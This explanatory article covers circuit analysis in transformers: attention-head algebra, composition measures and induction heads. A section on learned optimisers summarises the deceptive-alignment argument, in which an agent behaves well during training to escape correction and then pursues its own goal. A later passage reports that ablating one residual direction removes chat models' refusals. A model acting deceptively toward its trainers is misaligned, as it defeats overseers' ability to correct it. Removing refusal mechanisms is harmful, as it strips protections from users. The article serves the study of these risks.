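# Circuit analysis in transformers: finding internal algorithms, from induction heads to learned optimisers

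## Circuits, transformers and learned optimisers: the background

Circuit analysis is a way of working out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of neural networks, and researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network follows to turn input into output. Circuit analysis tries to recover those steps by tracing how the network's parts pass information to one another.

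A network can produce the same outputs by retrieving stored answers or by running a procedure that generates them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table, with every input-output pair stored in the parameters, could also compute any finite function that a system computes by processing representations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. The answers to the training pairs alone would not distinguish the early network, which had memorised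 them, from the late one, which calculates them.

Unseen pairs separate the two in this case, but new inputs can show that a network has some general method without showing which one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model, that differed only in their random seed. Each run chose the correct one of two names to complete a sentence 91 to 99 per cent of the time. To find the parts that carried the answer, the researchers replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads (components described below) with outputs from a different sentence, and counted how often the model then gave the other sentence's answer. They considered a set of heads sufficient if this happened on more than 90 per cent of prompts. One head was enough in two runs, while four runs needed two heads and three needed three. In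 the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which take text and assign a probability to every possible next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "A report about the Impressionists has", where the model predicts the last word. The question is why a model prefers "has" to "have" when the nearest noun, "Impressionists", is plural.

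A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 entries. Suppose each word of the sentence is one token. An embedding matrix, with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, turns each token into a vector. The model also receives information about word order, in a way that depends on its design. The vector at each position is the start of the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds its output to. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

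The model must predict the next word from the position of "Impressionists", where the stream begins with information about that word alone. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model with no layers between embedding and output can at best estimate how often each token follows the present one. After a plural noun, that estimate would, if anything, favour "have". The model also needs the information that the subject is "report".

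Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones by taking scaled dot products. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then forms the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by a further matrix and adds the result to the stream at the position of the query. For example, a head's query at "Impressionists" might match the key of a subject noun. The head would then put most of its weight on "report" and copy across the information that the subject is singular. Separate sets of weights determine which positions a head reads from (the QK circuit) and what it writes to the stream (the OV circuit).

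An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer follows the attention heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number to get its neurons' activations, multiplies those by a second matrix, and adds the result back to the stream. In the imagined case, MLP neurons might turn "singular subject" into support for "has". Elhage and colleagues note that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and at the time they understood these layers much less well than attention.

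Attention and MLP layers alternate many times (GPT-3 has 96 pairs). An unembedding matrix then converts the final vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the logit for "has" is 2 higher than the logit for "have", "has" is about seven times as probable.

Every head and every MLP layer adds its output to the same stream, and the unembedding is linear. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the gap between the two logits is therefore a sum of contributions from each component, which researchers can measure separately. Only a small number of heads may be involved. He and colleagues searched the ten Pythia runs for heads that carry the answer in subject–verb agreement, and found that sets of two to four heads, out of 144, were sufficient.

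### Circuits, from image networks to transformers

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The idea comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, an essay in the online journal Distill, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed treating a network as a graph, with features as its nodes and the weights between them as its edges. Features are directions in the activations that represent recognisable concepts. A circuit in their sense is a "computational subgraph" of the network.

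Their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons detects cars. It responds when features in the previous layers detect windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Other neurons detect curves, each at its own orientation. A curve neuron's positive weights follow the shape of the curve and connect it to simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, while its negative weights connect it to detectors of opposing orientation. Olah and colleagues tested their account by setting all the weights by hand to match it, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons. They argued that such claims are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

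The essay also reported that, in the layer after the car detector, the network spreads the car feature across neurons that mostly respond to dogs, so a single neuron is not always a clean unit of analysis. It further proposed that similar circuits form in different networks, but the researchers called their evidence for this anecdotal. The ten Pythia runs are evidence against a strong version of this proposal, at least where the units are attention heads.

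Elhage and colleagues, a group at Anthropic led by Chris Olah, extended the approach to transformers in 2021. The convolutions in an image network apply fixed weights at each relative position, so a researcher can see from those weights which part of an image excites which neuron. But an attention head computes which positions to connect for each text, using products of its weights with the contents of the residual stream, so no fixed table of connections describes what it does.

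The group started with very small transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers. In one-layer models, the heads amounted to look-up tables of three-token patterns. In two-layer models, a head could use an earlier head's output to form its own queries, keys or values, which the group called composition. The group described the two-layer models as "much more like a computer program running an algorithm", and researchers could now look in the weights for this difference between retrieving and computing.

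Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what each part does, and validating the description. If validation fails, the researcher has to revise the description or the choice of parts.

### Learned optimisers

Training might build a search procedure into a network, which is a particular concern for safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches a space of options, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition concerns internal structure, not behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in reliably because a designer searched for a shape that would,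 but the cap runs no search, so it is not an optimiser. Researchers still dispute which systems count as optimisers, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition exists.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce error. Because gradient descent searches among possible weights, Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimiser, and they call the criterion it applies the base objective. If the trained network also runs a search, it is a learned optimiser, for which they coined the term "mesa-optimiser". The criterion it uses to choose among its options is the learned objective, or mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, while the learned objective is whatever happened to produce good performance during training.

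Training might produce such a thing because a search procedure can be more compact than the answers it finds. For a long maze, a list of every turn takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours short descriptions could arrive at the general method even if it only ever saw one maze. Hubinger and colleagues give a second reason in the form of a toy model. Training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and giving the network the ability to do x units of search for itself costs f(x). Each situation then benefits from

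(P − f(x))/N + x

units of optimisation. As N grows, the share that training can give to each situation shrinks, while the network's own search applies in full every time. On this argument varied tasks favour learned optimisers and narrow ones do not, though the model leaves out a great deal, including whether gradient descent could reach such a solution in small steps.

The danger is that the learned objective may differ from the training objective. Gradient descent selects networks by their outputs, so a learned objective survives if it leads to good outputs on the training data, even if it is not the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red things would earn the same reward as one that seeks doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent that seeks red things would navigate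 competently to the wrong place. A system that keeps its skill but pursues an unintended goal is usually more worrying than one that simply breaks down under new conditions.

A tester who thought of painting the doors blue would catch that error. Behavioural tests are weaker against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid, and the first two rounds are training. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent has learned the objective of reaching corner B in as many rounds as possible. If it goes to B during training, the training process will rewrite its objective, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds and to B in the three rounds after, it reaches B three times. An agent that can work this out does best by behaving perfectly for as long as anyone can correct it, so its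 good behaviour in tests that resemble training is no evidence about its objective.

The scenario requires a learned optimiser to have an objective that extends beyond the current round, some model of the training process, and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative and judged that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous learned optimisers. They also said it would help to have a method for determining whether a network performs optimisation and what it optimises for. Circuit analysis is a candidate.

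### Present, used, or fully known

Claims about a network's internals vary in strength. The weakest is that some information is present in the activations. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity from them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example showing that the network may not use this information. A network receives three numbers, and its three internal units compute the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third alone. The output copies the second unit. Given 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers 2 + 3 perfectly, yet setting that unit to zero does not change the output. Probes can also succeed by picking up a property that only correlates with the intended one, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, and a powerful enough probe can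 exploit noise.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) formulates the test as selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Because damage of any kind may alter behaviour, a good experiment also removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, a control described in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). In an experiment by He and colleagues, five chat models refused 65 to 91 per cent of a set of harmful requests, but none refused more than 1.4 per cent after a single direction was removed from the residual stream. Refusal in these models depends on that direction, although the experiment doesn't show how they compute it.

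The strongest claim researchers can make about a network is that they know its whole algorithm. Nanda and colleagues came close to this for a network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network turns each number into sines and cosines at five main frequencies, which amounts to placing it at an angle on several circles. The attention and MLP layers then use standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each candidate answer c, the network sums the terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each main frequency w. These terms all reach their maximum when c is the right answer and partly cancel for other values of c.

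This formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track it during training, and they found that it formed before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when training removed the memorised answers, so the network's outputs were a late and misleading sign of what it had learned.

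Showing that a network contains a learned optimiser likewise requires progressively stronger evidence. A probe on a game-playing network's activations might recover the move the network will make two turns later. If altering that information changed the current move, that would show that the network uses it. To show that the network searches in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, a researcher would also have to find where it represents the alternatives, how it scores them, and how it selects the best one.

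## Reading an attention head from its weights

An attention head has four learned matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. Their individual entries reveal almost nothing, because the matrices act on the residual stream, whose coordinates have no fixed meaning. If someone rotated the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both corresponded to tokens, which have a fixed meaning. They did this for their attention-only models, and left biases and layer normalisation out of the algebra.

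### Where a head reads and what it copies

The heads in a layer work independently of one another. The usual description of a transformer hides this, because it stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. But cutting the large matrix into blocks, one for each head, turns the product into a sum:

W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

Here r¹ is the first head's weighted average of values, and W_O¹ is its block of the output matrix.

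Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models to read three names, such as John, Mary, Mary, and answer with the name that occurs only once. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50 per cent, while a model with two heads was always right. In the two-head model, one head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' embeddings, and the other's pointed mostly along the right name's embedding minus the wrong name's. Adding the two outputs largely cancels out the wrong name.

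The same rewriting simplifies a single head. Let x_j be the stream vector at position j, A_ij the attention weight that position i gives to it, W_V the value matrix and W_O the output matrix. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

In shorthand, the head applies A(x) W_O W_V. The attention pattern A(x) mixes positions, and W_O W_V transforms the vector from each position in the same way. W_O and W_V only act as a product, so Elhage and colleagues treat them as one matrix, W_OV.

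Queries and keys combine in a similar way. The query at position i is W_Q x_i, the key at position j is W_K x_j, and their dot product is x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j. With the usual scaling constant absorbed into the weights, the whole attention pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

and the product W_Qᵀ W_K is a single matrix, W_QK. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears in much of this research, the stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 64. W_OV and W_QK are therefore 768 by 768 matrices that each involve at most 64 independent directions. Two heads can easily use parts of the stream that don't overlap.

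W_QK appears only in the formula for the attention pattern, and W_OV appears only in the formula for the head's output given that pattern, so researchers can study which tokens a head attends to separately from what it copies from them.

Softmax is the only non-linear step left in these simplified models. Elhage and colleagues remove it by running the model twice on the same text. They record every attention pattern in the first run and hold those patterns fixed in the second. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, so a researcher can split any logit exactly into contributions from each token along each route. This method does not explain the attention patterns themselves. In the sentence about the Impressionists, a run with frozen patterns could show that "report" raised the logit for "has" through a particular head, but not why the head attended to "report".

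### From layers to paths

In a model with no layers, the logits come from a single table:

T = W_U W_E

W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Their product is a table of bigram statistics, which describe how often each token follows the current one. It can make "Obama" more likely after "Barack".

One attention layer puts another factor in the middle:

T = W_U (I + Σ_h A^h W_OV^h) W_E

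The I stands for the stream passing the layer unchanged, and the sum runs over the heads. Multiplying out gives

T = W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product with one factor for each layer into a sum with one term for each route from input token to logit. The direct path is still the bigram table, and each head adds a path of its own. Because the terms add, a researcher can examine them one at a time, but their number grows quickly with depth. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 terms: the direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer.

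In a one-layer model, two tables describe each head, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, gives the attention score between any present token and any earlier token. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of attending to an earlier token on the logit of every possible next token. Together, the tables give three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, made up of an earlier token, the present token, and a next token whose logit changes. In one of their examples, an earlier "Israel" and a present "K" raise the logit of "nes", which continues the name of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset.

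Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, which means predicting that the next token will be the same as an earlier one or closely related to it. Some of this copying makes up for a quirk of tokenisers. A name such as "Ralph" is often one token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier "Ralph" and make "alph" more likely as the next token.

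### Errors that the tables predict

A head stores its skip-trigrams in two separate tables, which forces it to make certain mistakes. Suppose a head helps to complete the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From both "in" and "at", it puts half of its attention on "keep". Its OV table for "keep" adds 4 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", before scaling by attention. The head therefore adds 2 to both logits after either "keep … in" or "keep … at", although it should raise only "mind" in the first case and only "bay" in the second.

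No choice of weights avoids this error, because the present word affects only how strongly the head attends to "keep", not the output of the OV table. If a is the earlier token, b the present one and c the next, the head's effect has the form f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c), with no factor that depends on b and c together. So a head that promotes "in mind" and "at bay" after "keep" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind". Two heads could avoid the error by handling one phrase each, and the direct path could reduce it by lowering the logit for "bay" after every "in".

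Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights. They think the arrangement probably helps the model overall, though they did not measure how much it reduces accuracy. The example shows that someone who has read the weights can predict a mistake before seeing the model make it.

A one-layer model can compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, because the attention weights of each head must add up to one. When a head attends more to one token, it attends less to the others, so the effect of "keep" depends on what else is in the text. The tables do not capture this dependence, which Elhage and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

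A model that reads "so good", "so bad", "not good" or "not bad" and must answer "plus" or "minus" cannot get all four right by adding up a fixed contribution from each word in favour of "plus". "So good" and "not bad" would both need positive totals, while "so bad" and "not good" would both need negative ones. But each pair contains the same four words, so the two totals in each pair must add up to the same number, which would have to be both positive and negative.

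Two heads can solve the problem. The first attends almost entirely to "not" if it is present, and then writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the adjective and gives the matching answer. The second attends to "so" if it is present, and then also writes nothing. Otherwise it gives the opposite of the adjective. Each head therefore writes nothing in half of the cases. A list of its strongest skip-trigrams would not make this obvious, so a reader of the tables also has to consider how tokens compete for attention.

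### A test for copying

The tables are too large to inspect entry by entry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore used a single number, based on eigenvalues, to judge whether a head copies.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only stretches or flips, so that Mv = λv for some number λ, its eigenvalue. When M is an OV table, v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that this combination, when the head attends to it, raises the logits of the same combination. For instance, v might have positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular ones. Plural words would then support other plurals and count against singulars. A summary score, in the form that Adhikari gives, is

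Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

It equals 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive real numbers and −1 if they are all negative real numbers. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so its score is close to 0.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were significantly copying, and the largest entries in their tables gave the same impression. In Adhikari's two-head model, the head that added the two names together scored 1, while the head that contrasted them scored 0.55. Elhage and colleagues found some heads that have large negative eigenvalues and attend mostly to the present token. They suggested that these heads may delete information from the stream to free up space.

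Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to arise by chance, but they do not prove it. For example, a vocabulary might have two tokens, where attending to the first lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the second's by 1, and attending to the second raises its own logit by 4 and lowers the first's by 6. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so the head gets a perfect score even though attending to the first token lowers that token's logit. Such cases can arise when the eigenvectors are not at right angles. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here −1 + 4, so a positive total shows only that attending to a token raises its own logit on average.

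It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw heads that help the model choose pronouns and verb forms by copying a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than particular tokens.

### Three kinds of composition

With a second layer, composition becomes possible. A head can use what the first layer added to the stream in three ways:

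- In Q-composition, an earlier head's output helps to form the later head's queries, so it affects what the later head looks for.
- In K-composition, the earlier output helps to form the keys, so it affects which positions match a query.
- In V-composition, the earlier output becomes part of the values, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved.

Adhikari measured Q-, K- and V-composition in a model with two layers of one head each, trained on the same task with names. He subtracted the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries, keys or values, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100 per cent without Q-composition, 93 per cent without V-composition and 27 per cent without K-composition.

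Q- and K-composition change the attention pattern, allowing patterns that no single layer could produce. An attention score is a product of a query-side vector and a key-side vector. When each vector is the sum of an embedding and some head outputs, the score also expands into paths, some of which combine information from several positions. In small two-layer models, K-composition mainly builds heads that continue repeated patterns.

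V-composition produces something simpler. The second head moves information that the first has already moved, so the pair acts like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, A² A¹, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices, W_OV² W_OV¹ (the raised numbers mark the layer). If each head attends to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause to find the previous clause's subject.

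A model may have very many virtual heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting chains of three or more. Virtual heads could suit small tasks that would leave most of a full head's 64 dimensions unused, such as carrying the tense of an earlier verb.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether virtual heads contributed much in a two-layer model. They froze the attention patterns and measured the loss (the model's prediction error) with only the direct path, then with single heads added, and then with pairs of heads. Adding the pairs made little difference. Because the patterns stayed fixed, the test covered only V-composition.

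### Measuring composition, and a corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues also proposed a way to find composition without running the model. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, the measure is

‖W_QK² W_OV¹‖ / (‖W_QK²‖ ‖W_OV¹‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. For Q-composition, the transpose of W_QK² takes its place, and for V-composition W_OV² does. The ratio is 0 if everything the earlier head writes falls outside the directions that the later head reads, and it rises as the strongest directions line up. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average value for random matrices of the same shape.

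The diagram first published for the two-layer model contained an error. It showed no significant Q- or V-composition, and K-composition with only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token. Reordering a product of matrices in a cycle preserves its trace and non-zero eigenvalues, but the library's code wrongly relied on the same rule for the Frobenius norm, which can change. As a result, the diagram showed how much the later head built its queries from the same part of the stream to which the earlier head had moved information. This is a distinctive property of heads that continue repeated patterns, so the diagram highlighted those heads and left out most other composition.

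The link with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected diagram as it was before, but the diagram shows more composition in the model. Two of the later heads also depend on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues report that the bug affected no other diagram, but the correction weakened their original observation that most heads in this model take no part in substantive composition.

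The ratio has proved harder to use in larger models. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact, and these pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. They got a much clearer signal after using singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one. One piece of head 6 in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above that head's average piece for its link to a head in layer 9. Deleting the best-scoring piece of such a head usually weakened the head's known effect on the later head by 7 to 14 per cent. The technique found channels of one or two dimensions for Q- and V-composition, but it failed for the K-composition case they tried.

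In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) attribute part of the difficulty to the ratio itself. It weights each direction by its strength, so a few strong directions can dominate the result, and it is sensitive to how the weights are scaled. Their alternative ignores strength and measures only how much the two heads' parts of the stream overlap. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures rank pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations lie between −0.25 and 0.19, so the two measures give different lists of the strongest links.

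Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, kept the original ratio and worked out exactly what to expect by chance. For a stream with d dimensions, the squared ratio averages 1/d when the two heads' directions are unrelated. Wang compared every pair of heads in seven models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, against this baseline. In GPT-2 small, 55 per cent of pairs were significantly above chance for K-composition and 34 per cent significantly below it. For V-composition, 25 per cent were above and 65 per cent below. All seven models showed the same pattern, for unknown reasons. V-composition is therefore uncommon in trained language models, as it was in the two-layer model, although some of the channels that Merullo and colleagues found use it.

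Nearly half of all pairs exceed chance, so exceeding chance is not enough to identify a circuit. Wang also compared each pair with others of the same kind and at the same distance between layers, which left 1,051 strong links out of 28,512 candidates in GPT-2 small. For all five heads known to continue repeated patterns, the top-ranked source of K-composition was the same previous-token head in layer 4. Yamagiwa and colleagues also found strong links from that head, using their own measure. Analysing the weights alone can therefore recover at least one known circuit in a model of this size. This analysis identifies which channels exist, but the model may use only some of them on a given text.

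### Beyond tables of tokens

Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing what it means to query a large database. No algorithm remains hidden, but the model contains too much for anyone to hold in mind. Individual entries can also be easy to misread. A head may have a weight of zero for some pattern because another head already handles it, and attention scores can't be compared directly across different present tokens.

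Layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Before a layer reads a stream vector, normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A researcher can fold everything except the division into the neighbouring weights, because the division depends on the input. It scales every path through that layer by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same, but paths through different layers are no longer directly comparable.

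The largest gap in this method is the MLP layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters. Their non-linear function stops the path expansion. A researcher can expand the paths into a neuron, and the paths from the last MLP layer to the logits, but cannot multiply through the neuron itself. Because many attention heads read from MLP layers or write to them, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method would explain less than the remaining third of the parameters.

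Chris Olah restated the framework in terms of features in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes. If a feature X detects some property of the present token, a related feature prev(X) records that the previous token had that property, and say(X) makes the model produce an output with it. A copying head's OV circuit maps X to say(X), and a previous-token head's maps X to prev(X). This explains why the eigenvalue test works in small models, where the embeddings approximate the simplest features X and the unembeddings approximate the matching say(X). A copying head connects each X mainly to its own say(X), so the table of connections has large positive numbers along its diagonal and therefore positive eigenvalues. The restatement also covers heads that copy grammatical number or tense, because X need not be a token.

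Features also help explain the attention patterns that freezing leaves unexplained. An attention score is linear in the query-side vector and linear in the key-side vector. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of one term for each pair of query-side and key-side features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the features don't capture. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied this decomposition to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C.

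Kamath and colleagues' earlier analysis froze the attention patterns, so it could show only that the answer "B" came from the letter B in the list of options. The expanded attention scores showed that the heads involved attend to positions with a feature for correct answers, and attend more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature on option B and adding it to a wrong option, and the results supported their account.

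The method explains scores before softmax, so it does not directly explain why one position received more attention than another. Some models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, so their scores depend on information that is not in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues think the method can be adapted to these models.

All of these methods take one head, or one pair, as the unit to explain. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) tests that choice on transformers trained to track several independent quantities, each with its own part of the residual stream. The task fixes only the heads' total contribution. After training, some heads specialised in one quantity, some shared one with other heads, and some contributed to several. In the last two cases, a complete description of one head's weights would cover only part of the computation.

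## The induction head: how two attention heads continue a repeated pattern

Elhage and colleagues called the heads that continue repeated patterns in their two-layer models "induction heads". If token B followed token A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely to come next when A appears again. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Suppose a tokeniser splits the surname "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". Once the name has appeared in a text, an induction head can make "urs" more likely after the next "D", even if the name was never in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains the term by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which one infers that what followed A before will follow it again.

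### Two heads, two steps

The algorithm needs two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it, and writes the token it finds there into the stream. Each position then holds its own token and, in a separate part of the stream, its predecessor.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, forms its query from the current token and its keys from the stored predecessors. Its attention score is high where the predecessor equals the current token, which is the position just after an earlier occurrence. Its OV circuit then copies the token at that position into the prediction.

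A head in the first layer cannot do this alone, because the stream at each position contains nothing about the neighbouring tokens. Take the sequence D A B C A. At the last A, a first-layer head can find the earlier A, but it can only copy A from there. It could also attend to B, but nothing stored at B shows that A came before it. Swapping B and C changes the right answer from B to C, but a head that ignores position would compute the same output for both sequences. The one-layer models of the previous section could only copy tokens that often follow the current one in the training data, which doesn't help with a new pair.

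*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a limit that also covers heads with position information. The proof uses a puzzle in which Alice has k bits and Bob has a number i. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing i, and Bob must then name her i-th bit. Her message must contain at least k bits, because Bob might need any of them.

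Sanford and colleagues turn the puzzle into a text by putting a question mark before the i-th bit and a filler token before every other bit. A second question mark ends the text, so a model that does induction must answer with the i-th bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last token is a weighted average over the text. Alice can summarise her bits' share of that average with one vector and one number per head, and Bob can add the rest himself. If the model were small, Bob could work out the i-th bit from a message of fewer than k bits, which is impossible.

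In a one-layer model, the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the bits of precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length. The theorem does not rule out induction by a wide one-layer model on short texts, but Sanford and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

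### A worked example

In the sequence D A B C A, the current token is the A in position 5. Suppose the induction head gives a score of 4 to each position whose stored predecessor is A and 0 to every other position.

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | A | D | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
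| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Position 3 gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), or 54.6 / 58.6, which is about 0.93.

For the copying step, suppose the OV circuit raises the logit of the token at each position by 5 times the head's attention weight on that position. The logit of B rises by 0.932 × 5, or about 4.66. The logits of C and D rise by 0.09 each, and the logit of A rises by 0.17 because A occupies two positions. If the four tokens started out equally likely, the probability of B goes from 25 per cent to about 97 per cent.

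A score of 4 would be too low for a long text. With 500 positions and one match, position 3 would get only 54.6 / 553.6 of the attention, or about 10 per cent, while a score of 10 would give it 98 per cent. The head also needs a position to attend to when nothing matches, or it would copy a blend of the whole text. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, induction heads without a match attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector at such a position is small, so the head adds little to the stream.

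If A has occurred several times, the head described here divides its attention among all the tokens that followed A. In the stricter formal task that Sanford and colleagues use, the only correct answer is the token after the most recent occurrence. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, notes that the task has a few variants, each with a slightly different solution.

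### The mechanism in the weights

The matching step corresponds to one term in the induction head's QK circuit. Let t_i be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. When the keys include the output of a previous-token head, the score between positions i and j contains the term

t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev W_E

Here W_QK belongs to the induction head and W_OV^prev to the previous-token head. W is a token-by-token table that compares the current token with the token before position j. In the worked example, W has 4 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W. The identity, Id, means that no head has moved the information on the query side. A^(h₋₁) is the attention pattern of the previous-token head, which has moved the information on the key side forward by one position.

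If this account is right, W should favour equal tokens and the OV circuit should copy, so both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by how positive the eigenvalues of each table were, and every induction head lay in the extreme corner where both were positive.

They considered whether the check was circular, since they had picked these heads for their strong K-composition. They replied that a large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues, and that the selection did not favour a positive OV circuit. The error later found in their composition diagram weakens the first part of this reply a little, because the faulty measure singled out induction heads. But that measure was still a norm, which does not depend on the signs of the eigenvalues.

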